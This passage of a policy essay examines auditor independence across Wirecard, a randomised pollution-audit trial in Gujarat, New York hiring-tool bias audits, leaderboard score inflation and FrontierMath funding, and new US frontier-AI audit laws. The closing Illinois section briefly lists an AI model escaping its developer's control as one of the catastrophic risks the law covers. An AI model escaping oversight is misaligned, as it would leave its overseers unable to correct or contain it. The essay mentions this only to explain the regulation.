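The administrator got a better chance of finding out in December 2025, when the Federal Court of Justice ordered EY to disclose and hand over its files on the audits for 2016 to 2019 and on Project Ring. A lower court had let EY withhold internal working papers and auditors' personal impressions. The Federal Court said that such papers might be exempt in individual cases, but that EY had not adequately explained why these should be. The administrator had asked too late for the files on 2014 and 2015.

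The files could show why EY issued a clean opinion a week after its second warning on March 29, 2017. The auditors may have received new evidence that satisfied them, or they may have decided to sign despite their doubts.

The criminal trial of Braun and two other former managers began in December 2022. After more than 300 days of hearings, the court plans to rule on January 14, 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026). Braun's written defence, onvista's *Stellungnahme zur Anklage*, argues that he knew of no manipulation and believed until the collapse that the escrow accounts existed. It notes that he was Wirecard's largest individual shareholder, and cites a database of 2 billion transactions a year as evidence that the partner business was real. EY is not on trial, so a conviction would not settle whether its auditors were negligent. But if the court finds that the partner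 business was real, the administrator's account of what EY missed would need to change.

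## An experiment that changed who pays the auditor: Gujarat, India

EY and KPMG differed in too many ways for the Wirecard case to show how much the payment arrangement mattered. An experiment avoids this problem by assigning the arrangement at random. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe one they ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. For two years, 240 factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors as usual, while another 233 had to accept an auditor whom the researchers picked at random and paid.

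### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, because government inspections seemed to be failing. The auditor visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons and samples its waste water and chimney gases. The auditor writes a yearly report, which goes to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A plant that files no report can lose its water and electricity.

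The safeguards were strict on paper. An audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and the board could decertify auditors who filed false reports. An audit firm could keep a client for at most three years in a row, a stronger rule than Sarbanes-Oxley's, which requires only the partner to rotate.

Low audit prices suggested that the safeguards were not working. Before the experiment, plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants that disclosed a payment paid 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the experiment, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. The board trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them, and industry sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished on the grounds that the board ignored them.

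### Four changes at once

The experiment covered small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. In the treated group, the researchers changed four things:

1. **Assignment.** They matched auditors to plants at random, and a plant could not refuse its auditor.
2. **Payment.** A central pool of money raised for the study paid 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever the auditor reported.
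3. **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges' certificates covered a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors they checked.
4. **Accuracy pay, in the second year only.** The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

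To score an auditor, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided the result by that pollutant's standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings vary. They averaged the results separately for the six water pollutants and the three air pollutants, then averaged those two figures. An auditor whose readings averaged 0.4 standard deviations too low for water and 0.2 too low for air would score −0.3. Differences in opposite directions cancel out, so the score is better at detecting slanted readings than careless ones.

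Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the plants that still chose their own auditors. The auditors had no warning, and the results affected neither their pay nor the board's decisions.

### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for suspended particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At plants that chose their own auditors, 73% of audit readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of back-check readings. Auditors reported that 7% of the plants were over the limit, while back-checks found that 59% were.

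The back-check readings did not cluster just under the limit as the auditors' readings did. They would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to pass, or if officials had set the limit at a level most plants could meet. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors reported. An auditor who had measured a very low reading would have had no reason to raise it, so these auditors had probably taken no measurement and written down an unremarkable pass. Much of the failure in Gujarat was therefore that auditors skipped measurements and made up numbers to hide it.

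The table covers all the pollutants. The figures for treated plants are approximate, because they come from adding up the study's statistical estimates.

| Share of readings | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| **Falsely reported as within the limit** | **28.8 points** | **5.4 points** |
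| At 75–100% of the limit, according to back-checks | 9.7% | 9.4% |
| At 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 36.7% | 17.9% |

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 23.4 percentage points, or about four-fifths, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16 to 31 points. Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest back-checker will sometimes disagree, but these differences should largely cancel out across hundreds of readings. Some false reporting continued. Auditors at plants under the new arrangement still reported 39% of particle readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in back-checks.

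Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's audits were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit when it was assigned to a plant than when the plant hired it. Because the same firms behaved differently depending on who had hired them, the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms, and a regulator could not have solved Gujarat's problem just by finding and banning the bad ones.

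### Less pollution from the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at treated plants, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.41. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the experimenters' research network, reports a 28% reduction.

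This evidence is weaker than the evidence on reporting. The estimated fall was 0.30 for water pollutants (standard error 0.16) and only 0.05 for air pollutants (standard error 0.06), which could easily be chance. The overall estimate also depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 (standard error 0.06). Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, because the same plants had a history of violations and were far above average on other pollutants too.

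The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could also be due to chance. The plants that cleaned up seem to have been those far above the limit, because a plant slightly over it had little to fear from an honest audit. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where they found pollution above ten times the limit.

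The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant, including cleaning up, and brought benefits worth $7,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions, especially about the harm pollution does.

### Which change mattered most?

The assignment of auditors to plants, pooled payment and back-checks all started together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some would not work alone. An auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still choose their auditors, the threat of back-checks has to outweigh the business an auditor gains from a reputation for leniency.

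The higher fee is unlikely to explain the result by itself. Auditors of treated plants received about 21,000 rupees more per audit than the market rate, but taking the measurements cost them roughly 26,000 rupees more, so honest work under the new system was, on average, slightly less profitable than inventing readings under the old one.

Reported pollution at treated plants fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations (standard error 0.09), relative to the other plants, just as accuracy pay began. The plants probably did not become dirtier overnight, so the auditors had probably become more honest. But around the same time, the researchers also scored each auditor's first-year readings to show how the formula worked, and reassigned plants among the auditors. Some auditors may have responded to learning how closely their work was being checked, rather than to the money.

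The treatment also had an effect without the bonus. Auditors of treated plants reported clearly higher pollution from the start of the first year, when there was no stated penalty for inaccuracy, although they may have expected the researchers to drop the worst auditors.

Back-checks may help even when clients choose and pay the auditor. After a surprise back-check at one of its clients, an audit firm reported more accurately at plants still under the old system, though Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

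### What happened to the scheme

Gujarat adopted much of the package. According to 3ie (2019), a non-profit that supported the study, the board approved the revised scheme in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015. The scheme included random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors, but 3ie does not mention accuracy pay. J-PAL adds that software makes the assignments, so neither auditors nor officials can influence them, and that plants pay the fixed fee. A plant therefore still funds its own audit but cannot use the payment to reward a lenient auditor.

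The board was still using random assignment for the 2020–21 audits, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020). ATIRA, which carries out such audits, says the board assigns its clients and sets its charges.

It is less clear whether the audits remained accurate. *Other important issues*, a chapter of the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's May 2022 report on air pollution, examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. Their air readings differed from the data from the board's inspections and automatic monitors. Only six reports calculated a plant's total emissions, and five of those calculations were wrong. The board had not challenged the auditors about the missing figures, and it kept the reports from the public. The national auditor concluded that the scheme's purpose was "defeated".

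The mismatches suggest that the board was making little use of what it received. They do not show that auditors had gone back to flattering their clients, because the chapter does not give the size or direction of the mismatches. The board's workload had grown from about 21,000 permits in 2008 to 73,500 in 2020, and in March 2021 about a fifth of its 513 posts were vacant. In the experiment, plants cut their pollution where they could expect the board to punish them. An understaffed board would weaken that incentive even if every audit were honest.

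Other Indian governments have borrowed parts of the design. Odisha State Pollution Control Board's *Third party inspection of medium risk industries (Orange category)* (2017) set up a scheme in which the board picks auditors at random and pays them, while plants pay the board 15,000 or 25,000 rupees a year. Plants that file an audit are exempt from routine inspection, so audits replaced inspections in Odisha, whereas Gujarat used both. Auditors who file false reports face blacklisting, but the circular does not provide for random back-checks to find them.

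According to 3ie, India's national clean air programme has encouraged states to copy Gujarat, and the US Environmental Protection Agency has cited the study in guidance to regulators. In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national Environment Audit Rules that require auditors to be assigned at random and leave their fees to later guidelines. But an auditor's tasks under the rules also include audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company behind the project. If companies can use these audits to satisfy regulators, the old conflict of interest could return. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and a lack of transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

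The national system is still being set up. In March 2026 the government chose the National Productivity Council to run it, but in *About Environment Audit Designated Agency* the council said only that application forms for auditors would be available "soon".

The researchers later tested other tools in India. One trial tested a market in pollution permits in Surat, where devices on the chimneys send live readings to the regulator. Plants in the market cut their emissions by 20% to 30%, according to J-PAL. Another tested published star ratings of factories in Maharashtra. Neither trial repeated the audit experiment, so the evidence for the full package still comes mainly from one two-year trial.

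### When a back-check has to repeat a judgement

A pollution back-check is easy to interpret because two people using the same equipment at the same outlet should get similar results. Two honest accountants, however, may value the same risky loan quite differently, so a single disagreement does not show that either is biased. Detecting bias in their valuations can take many back-checks.

Suppose honest judgements vary around the right answer with a standard deviation of σ, and an auditor's judgements are also slanted by an amount b. The difference between the auditor and an equally skilled back-checker then has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. For the slant to stand out at about twice the margin of random error, the number of back-checks must be roughly

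n = 8 × (σ / b)²

If the slant is half as large as σ, this takes 32 back-checks, and if it is a quarter as large, 128. A Gujarat team that visited 15 plants three times a year and measured seven pollutants per visit would produce 315 readings a year, and the colleges would repeat 63 of them. If an audit partner signed five opinions a year and someone repeated one of them in full, 32 back-checks would take 32 years. A regulator could speed this up by repeating individual judgements from each audit or by pooling results across a whole firm. The same arithmetic would apply to AI assessors paid from a common pool, wherever their verdicts depend on judgement.

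Back-checkers can also make the same mistakes as the auditor. If one rating agency had back-checked another's mortgage ratings in 2006, both might have assumed that house prices would keep rising, and their agreement would not have shown that the ratings were accurate.

Some parts of a judgement-based audit are still easy to repeat. A back-checker would not have needed any opinion about Wirecard's business to ask OCBC whether it held the company's money. PCAOB inspectors rarely take a second measurement of this kind.

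Assignment also works differently when an auditor needs months to learn a client's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year, but in that time the auditors could grow attached to the client. The Gujarat experiment is a poor test of that danger because its auditors spent about three days a year at each plant. It also did not test assignment without back-checks, which is closer to what Senator Franken proposed for credit ratings.

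Labour audits, in which auditors check suppliers' factories against a code of conduct on behalf of the brands that buy from them, provide some evidence on more subjective work. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did, which fits the Gujarat result. They also reported fewer when the audit team had visited that supplier before, had less training or experience, or consisted only of men.

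Changing the payer would therefore not remove other sources of variation, and a regulator that assigns auditors at random would still have to consider who is in the pool. But nobody assigned these labour auditors at random or back-checked their findings, so the patterns have more than one possible explanation. A team that reports fewer violations on its second visit may have become too friendly with the managers, or the managers may have fixed the problems it found earlier.

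## Paid checks of AI outputs so far: hiring-tool audits and model leaderboards

Many employers use software to score or sort job applicants. In 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, which forbids employers to use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Enforcement began in July 2023. The law was the first to require outside audits of commercial AI systems. As in Gujarat before the experiment, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, and nobody routinely repeats the auditor's measurements.

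### What a bias audit calculates

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* and the city's 2023 rules require one main statistic, the impact ratio. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool passes 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 20 / 30, or 0.67. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. In a full audit, the auditor calculates 23 ratios, covering two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and the 14 combinations of the two.

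Some tools score applicants instead of passing or rejecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants, which can hide a large gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1, which indicates no gap. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.33. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) counts this kind of mismatch among the main weaknesses of the city's audits.

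The audit does not test whether the tool picks good employees. A program that chose applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1. Auditors do not have to look for bias by age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

One person's score can sharply change the ratio for a small group. One of the city's worked examples includes four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom scored above the median. If one of those three had scored below it, the group's ratio would have fallen from 1 to 0.67. Auditors may therefore leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids meaningless ratios, but it often leaves the smallest minorities out of the audit's results.

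The rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants (Wright and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

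The missing audits do not prove that employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether its own use meets this test, so two companies using the same software can reach different answers. Of 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Others may have been unaware of the law, may have still been looking for an auditor, or may have posted the report where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no visible audit is breaking the law.

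Some employers apparently paid for an audit and then did not publish it. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked with the law, and several auditors among them said some of their clients had done this. Withholding an audit could make financial sense, because the maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone suing for discrimination. Wright and colleagues also noticed that one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but could not find out why.

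An auditor in this position has found the problem and told the client, but the client controls what the public learns. Having someone else choose and pay the auditor would not change that. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the city for a public register. The register would work better if auditors had to file the reports themselves.

In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors told the interviewers that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Selective publication would explain the difference, but many employers did publish unflattering results. Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. That is compatible with the earlier result, since an audit with only one low ratio among 23 still counts toward the 53%.

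### Who the auditors are and what they test

Under the city's rules, an auditor is not independent if it helped to develop or use the tool, or if it has an employment relationship with, or a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor. The rules do not count the audit fee as a financial interest. Unlike the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, they do not list services that an auditor may not sell to a client.

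Many of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed were auditing companies they already worked for. Several also sold advice on managing AI, and two of them found this more lucrative than helping with audits. Two interviewees worried that the fee could compromise an auditor's independence, while another argued that working closely with clients produced better data and therefore a better audit. In some early audits, the auditor was another department of the same employer.

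An auditor can easily favor a client through the choice of data. One of 16 people interviewed said that an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that the firm would never do so. Vendors, which often hold the data, were reluctant to release them. One client that had no data on applicants' sex assumed that half were women. The interviews don't establish how often auditors have slanted results.

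Some of the published audits relied on poor testing. Auditors may use artificial "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and about one report in six did. In at least one of these, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the audit showed nothing about how the tool treated real people.

Missing data is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and in several these people outnumbered everyone else. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* passed, and *x* applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere between

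s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose a tool passes half of all men and 40 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.8. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex and all of them were women, women's true pass rate would be between 27% and 60%, and their ratio would be between 0.53 and 1.2. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. That is a worst case, because the missing applicants will rarely all belong to one group. If they have the same mix of backgrounds as the known applicants, the figure falls to 28%.

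One auditor declared that hiring tools had "passed" even where most of the demographic data was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may be lenient, but a strict auditor could have the same public record if its clients published only the passes.

Readers may also learn little about an employer from the audit it posts. Employers can rely on pooled data from several users of the same tool if they contribute their own data. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on HireVue's hiring software that seem to include results from the same analyses. A JetBlue applicant therefore cannot tell how well the tool performs there.

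### The state comptroller's review

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relies mostly on complaints to enforce the law. In testimony on a city council bill, DCWP said it had not received many and would continue its "education-first approach".

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller found that three-quarters of its test calls to New York City's complaint line never reached the department that enforces the city's AI hiring law, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In one call, staff told the caller to take the complaint to the employer. The department had also examined 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

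Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that those 17 concerned audit quality, auditors' independence, data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. The department had found the 32 companies through lists published by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Those lists covered employers that had posted something, so the sample left out companies that had ignored the law altogether.

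The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, including better handling of complaints and more technical help with reviewing audits. But it declined to look for violations without a complaint, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate fully the possible violations the comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt, writing for DCI Consulting Group, expect stronger enforcement, as does DLA Piper, but both firms sell services to employers worried about enforcement. DCI also produced a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

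Since January 2026, Illinois has directly prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to tell people when they use it, according to a legal note from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

### Audits that vendors bought for themselves

Two vendors of hiring software had commissioned audits before New York required any. HireVue hired ORCAA, a firm run by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician known for criticising harmful algorithms. In January 2021 HireVue announced that the audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the report and argued in the magazine Fast Company that HireVue was misrepresenting it. The audit had examined one use of the software, tests for early-career candidates, and did not cover HireVue's analysis of facial expressions, which the company was then abandoning.

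The other vendor, pymetrics, assessed applicants through computer games. It paid researchers at Northeastern University, led by Christo Wilson, to check whether its software tested each hiring model against the four-fifths rule, as the company claimed. They examined the source code and concluded that it did. Some critics doubted the audit's independence because pymetrics employees co-authored the resulting paper, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). But outsiders could hardly have seen the code without the company's cooperation.

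The main dispute in both cases was about what the auditors were asked to check, rather than what they found. The Northeastern team did not set out to test whether doing well at the games predicted doing well at work. Both companies could truthfully report a favourable finding on what they had paid to have checked, and customers could easily mistake it for approval of the whole product.

### Chatbot Arena and the best of many tries

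AI developers also compete for places on public rankings. One of the most influential has been Chatbot Arena, which academic researchers launched in 2023. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical model turns millions of votes into scores. A model that leads another by *d* points should win a share of their contests equal to

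1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

Until 2025, few people knew that some developers could test many versions of a model in private and publish the score of only one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, ten from Google between January and March, and none from academic laboratories.

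This inflates scores as rating shopping inflated ratings before 2008, except that banks showed one security to several agencies, while AI developers showed several models to one scorer. If chance variation in the votes gives each score a standard deviation of σ, the highest score among ten equally good versions will be about 1.5σ too high on average, and the highest among 27 will be about 2σ too high.

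Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model to show the role of chance. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error of about 20 points imply a standard deviation (σ) of around 10. The best of ten identical copies would therefore gain about 15 points by chance, and the best of 27 about 20. A 15-point lead corresponds to winning only 52% of contests, but it can move a model up several places when scores are close.

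In practice the versions differ, and a developer that releases the best one really is releasing a better model, at least by the standards of Arena's voters. Let the versions' true quality vary with a standard deviation of τ. If a developer picks the highest of ten measured scores, the average gain splits into two parts:

- a real improvement of 1.54 × τ² / √(σ² + τ²);
- an overstatement of 1.54 × σ² / √(σ² + τ²).

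With σ at 10 points and τ at 20, the chosen model is about 28 points better than the average version, and its test score overstates its quality by another 7 points. The size of the total gain is unclear from the simulations by Singh and colleagues, who report about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

LMArena, the company that runs the ranking, replied that the simulation was flawed. It compared the argument to calling Stephen Curry's basketball shooting record unfair because he is the best of many players. It also said that any developer could submit more models, that it published scores only for released models, and that listing models nobody could use made no sense.

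This answers part of the criticism well. Real differences between versions are not bias, and if the published score rests only on votes cast after release, the overstatement disappears. But the reply does not address developers learning to please Arena's voters. Developers also collect users' questions through every private version and can use them for training. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights received about 30% between them. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mix containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a test that resembles Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks.

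Critics could point to Llama 4, which reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard with an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. Meta released a different version to the public, and that version ranked far lower when LMArena later added it.

Singh and colleagues want the operator to publish every score, including those for private versions, and to let each developer test perhaps three versions at a time. They also want it to announce when it removes a model, because they found that 205 of 243 public models had effectively disappeared from the contests, while the official list of retired models contained 47. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the ranking, and they began the study after noticing that Arena was showing one of Cohere's models less often than rival models. Cohere would gain from some of these changes. But readers don't have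 to trust the researchers to accept the result of the experiment with identical copies, because chance would produce similar gaps for any developer who repeated it.

### How the scorers earn their money

LMArena began as a university project and is now a business. It raised $100 million from investors in May 2025 and started selling evaluations that September to customers including AI developers. By December its sales were running at about $30 million a year, TechCrunch reported in January 2026. Artificial Analysis, which runs another widely used ranking, sells subscriptions to businesses choosing models and also sells private tests to AI developers. It says nobody can pay for a place in its public ranking. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, relies largely on donations but also does commissioned work for AI companies. Scale AI publishes rankings too, and it sells training data to developers.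 Meta, whose models Scale may rank, bought 49% of the company in June 2025.

Unlike issuers, who pay for their ratings, these developers do not pay for their public scores. The conflict of interest is closer to the one that consulting created for audit firms, because a scorer that embarrasses a developer may lose its other business with that developer. Subscriptions give scorers a reason to be accurate, since a company choosing a model wants an accurate ranking. Scorers also face more scrutiny than most certifiers. Several of them test the same models, and millions of people use those models every day, so a badly wrong ranking should not last long. An error of 15 points might last longer, because no ordinary user would notice it.

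### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. The next month OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about a quarter of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. A forum user, bruce, noted in a post that the acknowledgement of OpenAI's support is in the December 20 version of the FrontierMath paper.

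Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see both the questions and the solutions, except for a planned set of 50. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as the sponsor. Epoch could have told the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them did not know. Most had believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

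A developer that has a benchmark's answers can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to do this. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one reader advised Epoch to get the agreement in writing. OpenAI said it had not used the problems to guide o3's development, and nobody has shown that it did.

Epoch promised that in future it would disclose funding and data access from the start, to both contributors and the public. It also set about finishing the 50-problem set, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch had mentioned this safeguard in its first reply to critics, before the set was finished.

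A reserved set is a kind of back-check, because a model that has memorised answers should do worse on problems whose answers its developer never had. But 50 problems are too few to reveal a small advantage. If a model's true success rate is 25%, its result will typically vary by chance by about 6 percentage points on 50 problems and by almost 3 on the other 250. The gap between the two results would have to reach about 13 points to stand out clearly from chance.

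Epoch ran its own test when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the model solved about 10% of the problems. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, and the set of problems had since changed, so Epoch's result does not show that the earlier figure was false. Still, anyone who bought the released model because of the December announcement would have been disappointed.

### A proof that anyone can check

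On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that there was no paper for experts to referee.

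Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and no human could have read the proof in a day. Yet by the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in it. Volunteers had checked four things:

1. **The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.** It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it.
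2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it without errors and got the same output file.
3. **The code proves that statement, and not one that merely resembles it.** Two independent programs compared them.
4. **Every step is valid.** Several checking programs, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted the proof. They worked from an exported copy, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

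*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of those programs checked the whole exported proof in less than 28 minutes. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the main checks on the university's computers and published the scripts so that others could do the same. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports no errors in any of the 175,187 files.

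Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose claim they were testing. In a financial audit, that would be like letting the client operate the auditor's computer. It matters much less here because anyone who distrusts Claude Code can run the same checking programs without it.

The public could check the proof without relying on a paid certifier. In the reputation inequality, the chance of exposure was close to 1, since a single failed check would have been public within hours. People still had to judge whether the formal statement was the right one, but that statement is short and was in the library before the proof existed. Mathematicians also still had to understand the proof. Rubinstein's guide to it ran to 265 pages by November 22 and was still incomplete.

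Other claims about AI are harder to open to public checking in this way, even when the calculation is simple. Anyone with the applicants' records could calculate an impact ratio, but employers cannot publish those records without exposing the applicants. If Epoch released the questions and answers to a mathematics benchmark, anyone could rerun it, but developers could then train on them and the test would lose its value. In both cases somebody has to keep the evidence confidential, and the public has to trust them.

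## Auditors of frontier AI developers: who chooses and pays them

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models, hold most of the evidence about how dangerous those models are. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model or read a company's internal safety reports, and publishing everything would help hackers and competitors. In 2026 several American legislatures turned to private auditors, who would examine the evidence and report what they found.

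The new rules all leave the choice of auditor to the developer. They differ more in who else sees the auditor's report and what an auditor risks by being lenient. In the table, an IVO is an independent verification organisation, a private body that a government approves to assess AI systems.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who sees the report | What a good report brings | What a lax auditor risks |
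|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois (law) | Developer | Developer | Public and state officials, after redactions | Fulfils a legal duty | No penalty in the Act |
| California (two laws) | Whoever wants an audit | The client, at market rates | The client | Some weight in lawsuits over harm | Loss of IVO status or registration |
| Connecticut (pilot) | Company, from up to five IVOs | Not specified | IVOs report yearly to the attorney general | Evidence in some private lawsuits | Loss of approval |
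| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Presumably the developer | Government in full, public after redactions | Fulfils a legal duty | Loss of licence |

### Illinois: an audit against the developer's own plan

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. Illinois was the third state to make frontier developers publish safety information, after California and New York, and the first to require outside audits, according to DLA Piper (2026).

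From January 2028, a developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Every year it must also hire a third party to check that it has followed the plan and met the Act's other requirements. These duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model contributes to it in one of a few listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

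The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. This rules out the old practice in mortgage ratings, where an agency typically earned its fee only if it issued the rating. But accountants' professional rules already banned result-based audit fees when Andersen audited Enron, and a client can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. An auditor that charges $2 million a year and hopes to keep a client for five years has $10 million to lose if it upsets that client, even though no single payment depends on its verdict.

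The developer must give the auditor access to everything the auditor reasonably needs. For security, the developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The signed report must describe any important departures from the Act's requirements, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose the auditor's conflicts of interest.

The auditor does not have to judge whether the plan is adequate. The plan must cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous abilities and protects its models from theft, but the Act sets no limit on acceptable risk. A developer that promises only one weak test of whether its model can help someone make biological weapons, and runs that test, has done what its plan requires. The audits of HireVue and pymetrics had the same limitation.

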